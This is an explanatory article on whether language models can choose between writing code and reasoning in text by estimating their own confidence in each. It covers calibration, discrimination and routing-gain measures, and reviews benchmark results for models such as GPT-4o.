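# Can a language model tell whether code or text will solve a task? Self-estimated confidence as a way to choose, and its limits

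## Solving a task in code or in text, and letting the model choose

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can attack a problem with a definite answer in two ways. In text mode, it reasons in words to an answer. In code mode, it writes a program, and a computer runs the program to produce the answer. The two modes often disagree, and which one is right varies from task to task, so somebody or something has to choose between them. The option that takes the least effort is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed in each mode and use the one with the higher estimate. This works only if the model's estimates of its own chances are accurate enough, which is not obvious.

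Code is especially well suited to multiplying long numbers, because the program is a single line and the computer does the arithmetic exactly. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024), Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues gave a series of multiplications to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has since been superseded. It got 38% right when told to use only text, and all of them right when told to use code.

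For questions about dates, though, text worked better than code in the same study, with 88% right in text and 64% in code. In one puzzle, roughly paraphrased, Jane quit her job on 20 March 2020, 176 days have passed since, and the task is to find the date one year before today. In text, GPT-4o counted the days month by month, reached 12 September 2020, went back a year and picked the right option, 12 September 2019. In code, it wrote a program that read the current date from the computer's clock, subtracted 365 days and looked for the result among the options. The program never used the 176 days. Its individual instructions worked correctly, but it treated "today" as the day it ran instead of the day in Jane's story.

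### How the two modes work

In text mode, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and uses each result to produce the next. It has no separate calculator, so a wrong digit in an early step usually carries through to the final answer. If each addition is right 90% of the time, a chain of 50 additions has less than a 1% chance of being right throughout.

Real models show something like this pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Without a tool, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100%. Many of the errors came at borderline carries, where a column sums to 9 or 10, and these errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model errs on each such carry with probability p, a sum with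 n of them has no errors of this kind with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

How well a model solves a task in text depends heavily on how much reasoning it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that without any written reasoning, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got the first 15 digits of a product exactly right 14.2% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also at maximal reasoning, managed only 42.2%. So with maximal reasoning, GPT-5 rarely needed code for long multiplication, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same year, still did.

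In code mode, the model reads the question and plans the solution, and a separate program does the arithmetic. Suppose the question is how much money Olivia has left from $23 after buying five bagels at $3 each. The model names the relevant quantities and writes code that multiplies the number of bagels by the price, then subtracts the result from the initial sum. Other software extracts the code from the model's reply and passes it to an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in a language such as Python. The interpreter prints 8.

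In the simplest version, the process stops there. A code interpreter of the kind AI companies offer as a tool adds a loop, which *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes turn by turn. The model writes some reasoning and code, and the interpreter runs the code and returns the output. The model then continues with the problem, its earlier reasoning, its code and the output in its context, and may write more code or give a final answer. It can therefore fix code that produced an error or recheck a strange result.

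Current commercial systems routinely work this way. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that these systems often use tools for larger calculations. In the addition test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better with code execution than without, but Bie and colleagues traced its remaining errors to sums where it never called the tool or miscopied its output.

Program-based reasoning in this form dates from November 2022, when two teams published nearly the same idea within weeks. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's code-trained model Codex answer school-level word problems. It solved 72.0% of them by writing programs and 65.6% with chain of thought. When they replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with chain of thought. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues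 (2022; a different Chen from the 2024 study) reported an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought across mathematical and financial questions. They argued that a language model should express the reasoning and leave the computation to something built for it.

It seems fairly clear that the advantage of code comes from running it rather than from writing it. When Gao's team had the model predict its program's output instead of running the program, accuracy on the original word problems fell from 72.0% to 23.2%. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on 40 algorithmic tasks with six newer models. Reasoning in words scored 17.21%, code whose execution the model simulated scored 17.37%, and the same code actually run scored 48.84%. These tasks all have checkable answers and suit Python well, so the gap will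 not be this large everywhere.

### Why neither mode always wins

Running code has an advantage in exact calculation and in search, where a program can try thousands of combinations. It doesn't help the model turn a question into a program. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter doesn't check whether the program matches the question, so translation mistakes go uncaught. These mistakes are common. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures of Program of Thoughts on questions about financial reports and found that 47% had the wrong values in the variables, 33% had faulty logic and another 15% had both.

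Some tasks are also hard to program. In BoxLift, one of the 2024 tasks, the model must assign robots of different strengths to boxes of different weights so that they lift everything in few steps. A program for this has to check constraints, optimise and keep track of the remaining boxes. GPT-4o scored 57% in text and 30% in code. One of its programs looped forever on a problem where the text answer was at least partly right. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis before the code, the code score rose to 68%, so even on this task, whether code or text scored higher depended on how the model came to write its program.

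Text can work better when the wording needs interpretation, as in Jane's puzzle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the strict format of code narrows the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but the date results do not establish it, because in the earlier PAL experiments programs scored 76.2% on the same kind of question and text scored 64.8%. Those experiments used Codex, an older model, and a prompt with worked examples of date programs, and either difference could explain the reversal. The better mode for date questions can therefore change, and a rule that assigns task types to modes might need rewriting for each new model and prompt. This is much of the appeal of asking the model, since its estimate could in principle take its own strengths into account.

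Similar averages can also hide different strengths. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on visual puzzles in which a rule separates two groups of drawings. Once it had the rule, the model had to sort new drawings, either by reasoning in words or by writing programs. Overall accuracy was 83.5% with words and 82.1% with programs, but programs did better on spatial rules (79.2% against 74.4%) and words did better on conceptual ones (90.4% against 85.8%). A combined system, which used a program only if it had sorted at least 90% of the training drawings correctly, reached 86.5%, three percentage points above words alone.

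A model that writes code may still do its reasoning in text. In the game of 24, the player must combine given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 3, 4 and 6 and told to use code, GPT-3.5 first claimed in prose that (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) equals 24, when it equals 5. It then wrote a program that only evaluated and printed that expression, so running it added almost nothing to the written reasoning. Without the instruction, the same model wrote a program that looped through the possible expressions and tested each, as a programmer would.

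GPT-4o solved 5% of these games when simply told to use code, compared with 23% in text. With a longer general-purpose prompt taken from AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents, it solved 88%. Every answer under both code prompts contained code. A model's estimate of its chances "in code" therefore depends on which sort of program it is about to write, and the user's phrasing can change that.

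There is less evidence on forced modes in newer models. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school problems), AIME and HMMT (both competitions). The prompts either allowed free chain of thought or restricted the models to executable code, natural-language comments, both together, or no written reasoning. With no cap on length, success rates ran from 79 to 100% on GSM8K and from 3 to 83% on HMMT. Comments alone matched or beat free reasoning in most combinations of model and benchmark.

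The team then capped output on AIME problems at 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the length each model had used when unrestricted. Gemini solved 43% of the problems in code at the 30% cap and 47% at the 50% cap, but none in comments at either. It did better, at 67%, when it wrote no reasoning under the 10% cap. DeepSeek also did better without reasoning, scoring 53%, compared with 17% when it reasoned freely at the 50% cap. Grok scored 90% in both code and comments at the 30% cap.

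Su's team think that a half-finished program keeps more of its meaning than a half-finished paragraph. A simpler explanation, which the design does not rule out, is that the truncated comments never reached an answer. The capped scores all look like multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 problems per setting, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between Gemini and Grok is far larger. The better mode depends on the model even when the benchmark and the cap are the same.

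### Three policies and two kinds of confidence

If neither mode dominates, it is worth comparing policies for choosing between them. A fixed policy uses code for every task or text for every task. It requires no judgement, and its accuracy is the accuracy of that mode. Self-routing lets the model choose for each task. The model may choose by stating its confidence in each mode and using the mode with the higher number, or it may choose by acting, as a model with a code interpreter does whenever it writes a program or answers without one.

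The hindsight oracle is a hypothetical chooser that sees the results of both code and text and picks a correct one if there is one. It can't be used in practice because it requires the right answer, but it shows how much choosing could improve accuracy. Its accuracy equals that of the better fixed mode plus the share of tasks that only the other mode solves. For GPT-4o on multiplication, that share is zero because code solves every task. On the date questions, text alone is 88% accurate, so the oracle's accuracy is between 88% and 100%, depending on how often code succeeds where text fails.

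Choosing between modes sometimes adds very little. In the experiment by Tong and colleagues, running the code solved 48.84% of the problems, and having the model trace the code without running it solved another 1.61%. An oracle choosing between the two would solve about 50.5%, barely more than always running the code. Both routes start from the same program, so they overlap more than code and free reasoning might. Self-routing can score no higher than the oracle, and it can score below both fixed modes if the model often misroutes tasks, meaning that it sends them to the mode that fails when the other would have succeeded.

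The timing of the estimate also matters. In-advance confidence is the estimate the model gives before it attempts the task. After-the-fact confidence is the estimate it gives once it has an answer, when it can also draw on a finished derivation, a program's output, or perhaps an error message. But to compare modes after the fact, the model has to attempt the task in both and then choose between two finished answers. In-advance confidence can avoid the second attempt, but it is harder to get right. On Jane's puzzle, GPT-4o would have had to predict, before writing any code, that its program would use the wrong calendar.

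The self-estimate prompt that Chen and colleagues wrote asks the model to judge an approach both before and after trying it. The model first scores its confidence from 0 to 10 for code and for text, with reasons, and chooses the approach with the better chance, starting with text if the scores are close. It then solves the task and reflects on whether the approach worked or whether it should switch. Only the two scores are confidence stated in advance. Choosing by them helped GPT-4o, but most of the other models did worse than they did with either code or text alone. Advance confidence is harder to distinguish from later judgment in models that reason at length before they reply. Such a model may have half solved the problem by the time it states a score, and the score then reflects an attempt that the user never saw.

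## What a confidence score must get right to choose between two modes

When a model chooses between code and text by its stated confidence in each, only which score is higher affects accuracy. Most research on model confidence measures other properties, such as whether the scores match actual success rates or separate solved tasks from failed ones, and a model can do well on both of these and still choose badly.

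### Four measures

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's success rate, so that the model solves about 70% of the tasks it gives a confidence of 0.7. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group tasks by stated confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Say a model attempts 100 tasks in code. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and solves 48, or 80%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.4 and solves 22, or 55%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

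Overconfidence is average confidence minus the actual success rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) applies this definition to programming tasks. In the example, both figures are 0.70, so overconfidence is zero. The model was too confident about the first group and not confident enough about the second, and the two errors cancel. If it had given the second group 0.8, its average confidence would have been 0.86 and its overconfidence 0.16.

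Discrimination is how well confidence separates solved from failed tasks within one mode. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. The example has 70 solved and 30 failed tasks, which make 2,100 solved–failed pairs. The solved task has the higher score in 864 pairs, and the scores tie in 972. AUROC is (864 + 972/2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

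Calibration and discrimination are independent. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the example of a score slightly above 0.5 for every positive case and slightly below 0.5 for every negative one. This score has an AUROC of 1, but each value is almost 50 percentage points off. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) give the reverse case in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*. If a cheap model is right 90% of the time, a score of 0.90 on every request is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the requests the model will get wrong from those it will get right.

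Between-mode ranking is whether the mode with the higher confidence score on a task also has the better chance of solving it. Researchers can't observe those chances, so they estimate the ranking from outcomes. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called concordance to study choices among models. Applied to modes, concordance is how often the successful mode had the higher score, counting only tasks that exactly one mode solves. If there are ten such tasks and the successful mode had the higher score on seven, concordance is 70%.

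### Calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary

Suppose code solves 70% of a set of tasks and text solves 60%. A model that reports 0.7 confidence for code and 0.6 for text on every task is perfectly calibrated in both modes. But it always picks code, so it solves 70% of the tasks, the same as using code every time without estimating confidence.

Now suppose these averages come from two equally common types of task. On calculations, code succeeds 80% of the time and text 50%. On questions that depend on wording, code succeeds 60% of the time and text 70%. Using the better mode for each type would give 75% overall. A second model overstates every true chance of success by 0.2, so it reports 1.0 for code and 0.7 for text on calculations, and 0.8 for code and 0.9 for text on wording questions. The model is severely overconfident, but it still picks the better mode for both types and achieves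 the 75%.

The model can still choose the better mode because it overstates its chances equally in both. If it overstated only its chances in code, it would report 0.8 for code and 0.7 for text on the wording questions, and would again choose code for everything. So for choosing a mode, the difference between a model's overconfidence in code and in text matters more than the amount in either.

Even if confidence is calibrated separately for each mode, choosing the mode with the higher score can be less accurate than always using one mode. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success in either mode. On the hard half, code succeeds 50% of the time and text 30%. The model's confidence in code matches these rates, at 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones. Its confidence in text is 0.6 on every task, which is the average success rate for text. Both scores have an ECE of zero.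 But the model chooses text on every hard task, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and succeeds 30% of the time instead of 50%. Its overall accuracy is 60%, compared with 70% for always using code.

Joint calibration would prevent this. It requires that, of all the tasks given 0.5 for code and 0.6 for text, code solves 50% and text solves 60%, and likewise for every other pair of scores. The mode with the higher score then does better on that group of tasks, so choosing it can't do worse on average than always using the better of the two modes. Joint calibration is a much stronger requirement than a low ECE in each mode, and it can't be checked by testing one mode at a time.

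Recalibration can still help when it corrects scores that err by different amounts. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) had eight small models answer school mathematics problems. For each problem they kept the answer with the highest confidence, computed from the probabilities the models gave to their own words. This got 54.5% of the problems right. Rescaling the confidences raised that to 58.5%, still well below the 66.0% from always using the best single model.

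### Confidence that only tracks difficulty

High AUROC in each mode can be just as misleading, because some tasks are hard in both. Shi and Assunção (2026) illustrate this in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* with a toy set of software problems, half easy (90% chance of success) and half hard (10% chance). A score that depends only on whether a problem is easy reaches an AUROC of 0.90.

If code and text both follow this pattern, a model can report 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones in both modes. Its confidence is then calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.90 in each mode, but it gives no basis for choosing between them because code and text get the same score on every task. The overconfident model always chose the right mode for calculations and wording, yet its AUROC is only 0.62 in code and 0.60 in text. Ranking the two models by AUROC alone would therefore put the one that chooses correctly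 far below the one that cannot choose.

Routing requires comparing options on the same task, but AUROC can depend very little on that comparison. Shi and Assunção took attempts by seven AI models at 500 real software issues and scored each issue by how many of 16 other models had failed it. This score predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Two models' attempts at the same issue always get the same score, so it can't tell them apart. This hardly lowered the AUROC, because 99.66% of the pairs used to calculate it compared different issues.

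Confidence in one mode limits what the other can add. If text has a 90% chance of success, switching to code can gain at most ten percentage points. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, make this argument about external tools such as calculators and web search. A model's performance without a tool limits how much the tool can help, but predicting the actual benefit also requires knowledge of the tool. Similarly, a correct prediction of failure in text shows that there is room for code to do better, but not whether it will.

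### The gain from routing

Routing affects accuracy only on tasks that exactly one mode solves. Let a be the share of tasks that only code solves and b the share that only text solves. Let f_a and f_b be the fractions of these two groups, respectively, that the model sends to text.

Compared with always using code, the model gains a task whenever it sends one that only text solves to text, and loses a task whenever it sends one that only code solves to text. Everything else comes out the same. So:

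Gain over always code = b × f_b − a × f_a

Compared with always using text, the model gains the code-only tasks it keeps in code and loses the text-only tasks it fails to send to text:

Gain over always text = a × (1 − f_a) − b × (1 − f_b)

Suppose there are 200 tasks and both modes solve 90 of them, with a = 0.25, b = 0.10, f_a = 0.3 and f_b = 0.6.

| Which modes solve the task | Tasks | Sent to code | Sent to text | Solved after routing |
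|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only code | 50 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Only text | 20 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Both | 90 | any | any | 90 |
| Neither | 40 | any | any | 0 |

Letting the model choose solves 137 tasks (68.5%), which is 1.5 points worse than always using code (140 tasks, 70%) and 13.5 points better than always using text (110 tasks, 55%). The model's choices contain information, since it sends text-only tasks to text (f_b) twice as often as code-only tasks (f_a), while a random chooser would send both at the same rate. But there are 2.5 times as many code-only tasks as text-only tasks, so f_b would have to be more than 2.5 times f_a to beat always using code.

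Shihab and colleagues found this pattern in an early test of four small models on 100 school mathematics problems. Compared with using the best single model, choosing the most confident model solved an additional 10% of the problems but failed on 13% that the best model had solved, a net loss of three percentage points.

Concordance gives the same result in another form. In the example it is 47 out of 70, or 67%, while a model that always rated code higher would score 50 out of 70, or 71%. Routing beats always using code only if its concordance exceeds that model's, which is a / (a + b), so 50% is the wrong benchmark whenever one mode is stronger overall. AUROC has a similar problem when researchers pool several systems. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that assigned every task the same difficulty still reached an AUROC of 0.715 because the systems' overall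 abilities were part of the score.

A model that overuses text, the weaker mode, may improve if it chooses text only when its confidence in text exceeds its confidence in code by some margin. Suppose a margin reduced f_a from 0.3 to 0.1 and f_b from 0.6 to 0.4. The gain over always using code would then be 0.04 − 0.025, or 1.5 points, compared with a loss of 1.5 points without the margin. This effect depends on whether the model's choice of text is more reliable when the difference in confidence is larger.

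The formulas assume that asking for the estimate doesn't change the answers in each mode. If it does, a and b change too, and the measured gain reflects better or worse answers as well as better choices. Two tests support the assumption. *Darmok* (2026) compared prompts with and without a request for confidence on 463 crossword clues. Removing the request lowered accuracy by 0.32 points for a Gemini model and 0.27 for a Claude model, both well within chance variation. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) also found no effect on accuracy across eight tasks.

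Neither test involved a choice between code and text, and asking for reasons may have a different effect from asking for confidence alone. When *Darmok* removed the explanation as well as the confidence, the Gemini model lost 3.94 points. Chen and colleagues ask for reasons along with the scores in their self-estimate prompt, and writing an analysis before the code had a large effect on GPT-4o's results on BoxLift. Collecting the estimates in a separate conversation, as Barkan and colleagues did, is safer because nothing the model writes about its chances can then affect its solution.

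### Why the hindsight oracle flatters

The hindsight oracle succeeds whenever either attempt does, so its score is often well above what any advance chooser could reach. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose code and text each succeed half the time on every task, independently of one another. Both fail a quarter of the time, so the oracle scores 75%. No advance chooser could score above 50%, because neither mode is more likely than the other to solve any given task.

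An oracle gap can appear even when one option is better on every task. In another of Shi and Assunção's toy examples, one model has a 70% chance of solving each problem and another has a 60% chance. The first model is always the right choice, so routing can't improve on 70%, yet the oracle scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%. The 18-point gap comes from having a second attempt, and running the first model twice and keeping any success gives 91%.

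*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) distinguishes the oracle's score from the best expected score when the mode is chosen in advance. Choosing in advance can do no better on a task, on average, than the mode with the higher chance of success. The oracle succeeds if either mode does, so its score also depends on how often their successes coincide. If each mode has a 50% chance of success, the oracle scores 50% when they always succeed together, 75% when their successes are independent, and 100% when exactly one succeeds every time.

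Running each mode several times per task and crediting the oracle with the higher success rate reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the mode that comes out ahead has often just been lucky. In the coin-flip case, where the true figure is 50%, the estimate is 75% with one run per mode, 69% with two and still 59% with ten. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *The Capability Frontier* that this effect inflated accuracy estimates by up to 8.7% with ten or fewer runs of each model. A cleaner method uses half the runs to pick the mode and the other half to score it.

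The share of a real gap that is due to luck varies between studies. In Shi and Assunção's data, the best model solved 76.8% of the issues and at least one of the seven solved 86.8%. That ten-point gap was no larger than in simulations where the models ranked in the same order on every issue. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) ran three models 30 times on each of 500 mathematics problems. Picking the best model for each problem added an estimated 1.27 points over the best single model, and keeping any correct answer from all three added another 0.59. Lu and colleagues found less luck. When they judged each of nine models by the majority of ten answers instead of by one, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%.

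These studies all compare models. Code and text probably differ more systematically than two similar models do. For example, GPT-4o always solved some multiplications in code that it mostly failed in text. Luck may therefore account for less of the gap between modes, but an experiment with one run per mode can't show whether it does. The formulas for the gain remain correct for such an experiment, but some of the tasks counted in a and b will be there by chance, and no confidence score could have predicted which mode would solve them.

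### When a cheaper mode is worth choosing

When both modes solve a task, or neither does, the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy, so the task should go to the cheaper mode. This is true of 130 tasks in the 200-task example, so a good chooser could save money on those without changing which tasks are solved.

When the more expensive mode is also more likely to succeed, the choice depends on what a correct answer is worth. If that is V, code is worth its extra cost when

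V × (chance in code − chance in text) > cost of code − cost of text

If V is 50 cents, text costs 1 cent and code costs 3 cents, code is the better choice only when it is more than four percentage points more likely to succeed. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove that a rule of this kind is optimal for a fixed budget. For each query, the best policy is to pick the option with the highest estimated quality minus λ times its cost, where λ converts cost into units of quality and corresponds to 1/V here. The proof takes the estimates as given, and the paper stresses that routing fails if they are wrong.

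When costs count, the confidence scores must get the size of the difference between the modes about right, as well as the order. Suppose the true chances of success are 0.72 in code and 0.70 in text, but the model reports 0.90 and 0.70. The order is right, but choosing code spends 2 cents on an improvement worth 1 cent. Overstating both chances by the same amount still does no harm, because the difference stays the same.

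A cut-off on the cheaper mode's score is a poor substitute for the difference between the two modes' scores. Elbakoury and colleagues consider two types of request. The expensive option raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A rule that selects the expensive option whenever the cheap one scores below 0.80 gains 0.01 on the first type and misses a gain of 0.19 on the second. The hardest tasks should not always get the expensive option either, because both options may fail on them. Wang, White and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* that giving a stronger model the hardest fifth of queries produced 6.3 points less accuracy than giving it the next-hardest fifth.

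Lower cost can also justify using a router that is less accurate than always choosing code. Suppose the model in the 200-task example sends 80 tasks to text. Its average cost is 2.2 cents per task, compared with 3 cents for always choosing code. Wang and colleagues compare routers with a random mix of two options at the same cost, and none of the six commercial routers they examined could beat that mix. Here the mix would send 40% of tasks to text and score 64%, which is below the model's 68.5%. Compared with always choosing code, the model is 1.5 points less accurate but saves 0.8 cents per task, which is worthwhile if a correct answer is worth less than about 53 cents. If asking for the two scores costs 0.2 cents per task, that threshold falls to 40 cents.

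## The direct test: self-estimated confidence against fixed modes on 14 tasks

Chen and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test of whether a language model can choose between code and text by stating its confidence in each. They published it in October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all six models they tested. With their method, Self-estimate Score, GPT-4o did better than with code alone or text alone, but the other five models did worse than with code alone. The paper's appendix breaks the results down by task and mode, so readers can check how much of GPT-4o's improvement came from choosing well.

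### The tasks and the prompt

The six models were four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1-preview), Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Only o1-preview reasoned at length before replying by default, because OpenAI had trained it to.

Five of the 14 tasks are mathematical: multiplying whole numbers, the game of 24, school word problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard), and competition problems in geometry and in counting and probability. Four are logical: date questions, true-or-false puzzles told as a story (Web of Lies), putting objects in order from clues, and deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the start. Four involve planning: finding a path for a robot, lifting boxes (BoxLift), moving coloured boxes to matching targets with robot arms (BoxNet), and stacking blocks in a given order (Blocksworld). In the last task, the model counts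 how many times a letter appears in a long word and gives its positions.

The team picked tasks that a program can in principle solve but that were still hard for models. This selection favours code. On everyday questions, many of which no program can answer, always using code would work much worse than it did here.

Five models did all 14 tasks. o1-preview did only five, chosen because it still performed poorly on them: the game of 24, path planning, BoxLift, BoxNet and Blocksworld. Each task had more than 300 trials, which the team considered enough to ignore random variation. That is reasonable for large gaps, but when success rates are near 50%, the difference between two methods on one task has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a small gap on a single task is weak evidence that one method is better.

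For the always-code policy, the team added one sentence to each question, telling the model to answer with code. The always-text policy used a matching instruction for text. A program that ran for more than 30 seconds counted as a failure.

The Self-estimate Score prompt is much longer. The model scores both modes, chooses one, solves the task and reflects in a single reply. The prompt includes an instruction to run any code the model writes, but the program only runs after the reply is finished, so the model reflects without having seen the program's output and can't switch to text in response to an error message.

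The prompt also requires a model with close scores to start with text and then add code if necessary, so the higher score doesn't always determine the choice. It doesn't define "close", so a model that gave code a 9 and text an 8 would probably start with text, even if those scores were accurate.

The rule's margin favours text, which was the weaker mode on average across the six models.

### The averages

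Chen and colleagues report a normalised score. For each task, they divide a method's success rate with a given model by the best rate any tested method achieved with that model, then average over tasks. A method that matched the best result on every task would score 100. Normalising gives more weight to tasks on which every method does badly. GPT-4o's best result on BoxNet was 37%, so one percentage point there counts as 2.7 points, but as one point on letter counting, where the best result was 100%.

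The table gives the published normalised scores and, as a check, plain average success rates calculated from the results for each task.

| Model | Self-estimate, normalised | Always text, normalised | Always code, normalised | Self-estimate, plain | Always text, plain | Always code, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 72.9 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.5 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
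| GPT-3.5 | 59.2 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 |
| o1-preview (5 tasks) | 75.3 | 81.9 | 93.3 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 69.4 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 50.2 | 46.2 | 54.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 49.1 | 68.1 | 69.2 | 26.5 | 28.3 | 41.5 |
| Mean | 69.4 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 57.8 |

On either measure, GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that did better with self-estimation than with always using code. The comparison with always using text was closer. On normalised scores, self-estimation was better than text for GPT-4o and marginally better for GPT-4o-mini. On plain averages, it was better for GPT-4o and Claude, and its mean over all six models was nearly identical to the mean for text. Without o1-preview, which had a short task list, the normalised means are 68.2 for self-estimation, 72.2 for text and 73.9 for code, so the short list doesn't account for the result.

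Self-estimation also used more tokens, the word fragments that AI companies usually charge for. It averaged 1,408 per question, against 1,016 for always using text and 683 for always using code. Running times were similar, at 10.0 seconds for self-estimation, 11.7 for text and 10.3 for code. For the typical model in this test, self-estimation used about twice as many tokens as always using code and gave fewer correct answers.

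### Which mode the models chose

For every task except BoxLift and BoxNet, the appendix lists the right and wrong answers separately for code and text, so we can calculate the share of questions each model answered in code. Under the self-estimate prompt, this share averaged 46% for Claude, 42% for GPT-4o, 20% for Mixtral, 11% for GPT-4o-mini and 3% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 therefore came very close to always using text, although its plain average was more than 12 percentage points higher with code.

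Multiplication and letter counting are the clearest tests of these choices, because code solved every question in both tasks for four of the models.

| Model | Multiplication, always code | Multiplication, self-estimate | Share answered in code | Letters, always code | Letters, self-estimate | Share answered in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 91 | 81% | 100 | 93 | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 42 | 33% | 100 | 51 | 0% |
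| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 24 | 15% | 100 | 5 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 | 87 | 82% | 100 | 34 | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100 | 59 | 89% | 82 | 4 | 3% |

When code always succeeds, every question answered wrongly in text was misrouted. By that measure, GPT-4o misrouted 9% of multiplications and 7% of letter questions, while GPT-3.5 misrouted 76% and 95%. GPT-4o correctly answered about half of the multiplications it chose to do in text, compared with 38% when it had to do all of them in text, so it may have chosen text for some of the easier ones.

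GPT-4o-mini never used code to count letters. It may have been more confident in text, in which case its self-assessment was wrong. Or it may have scored the two modes similarly and followed the rule to start with text, in which case the problem was the rule and the model's failure to add code afterwards. The split between code and text answers doesn't show which happened, because it records only the form of each answer and not the confidence scores.

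Choosing text accounted for only part of the lost accuracy on the letter questions. GPT-4o-mini got 78% right when told to use text for every question, but 51% under the self-estimate prompt, where it also answered every question in text. It got 100% when it always used code, so 22 points of the 49-point shortfall correspond to choosing text and 27 to worse answers in text. For GPT-3.5, which scored 44% when told to use text, the corresponding figures are 56 and 39 points.

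A strong preference for text hurt less on other tasks. GPT-4o-mini used no code on eight of the 12 tasks with a split, and on six of those eight, always using text did at least as well as always using code. Its average suffered mainly because code was better for letter counting, one of the other two tasks, and because the model also answered two thirds of the multiplications in text.

### Where GPT-4o's gain came from

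Self-estimated confidence succeeded only with GPT-4o, so the table shows that model's results by task. Tasks with a split come first, in order of how much better code did than text, followed by the two tasks without a split.

| Task | Always text | Always code | Self-estimate | Share answered in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 38 | 100 | 91 | 81% |
| Letter counting | 71 | 100 | 93 | 79% |
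| Path planning | 44 | 71 | 71 | 100% |
| GSM-Hard | 80 | 82 | 79 | 39% |
| Navigation | 95 | 94 | 99 | 20% |
| Counting and probability | 87 | 84 | 90 | 36% |
| Geometry | 73 | 68 | 72 | 5% |
| Web of Lies | 86 | 79 | 88 | 0% |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 79 | 82 | 29% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40 | 50 | 1% |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 66 | 68% |
| Dates | 88 | 64 | 81 | 43% |
| BoxLift | 57 | 30 | 34 | not given |
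| BoxNet | 30 | 37 | 25 | not given |

Self-estimation beat both fixed modes on only four of the 14 tasks. On three of them (navigation, Web of Lies, and counting and probability), it beat the better mode by two to four points, which could easily be chance. On the game of 24, the margin was 43 points.

Choosing between the fixed-mode answers can't produce a result like that. GPT-4o solved 23% of the games with text and 5% with code, so always choosing the mode that worked would have solved at most 28%, and only if the two modes never solved the same game. With the self-estimate prompt, GPT-4o solved 66%. It solved most of these, 59% of all games, with code, so the prompt must have led it to write better programs.

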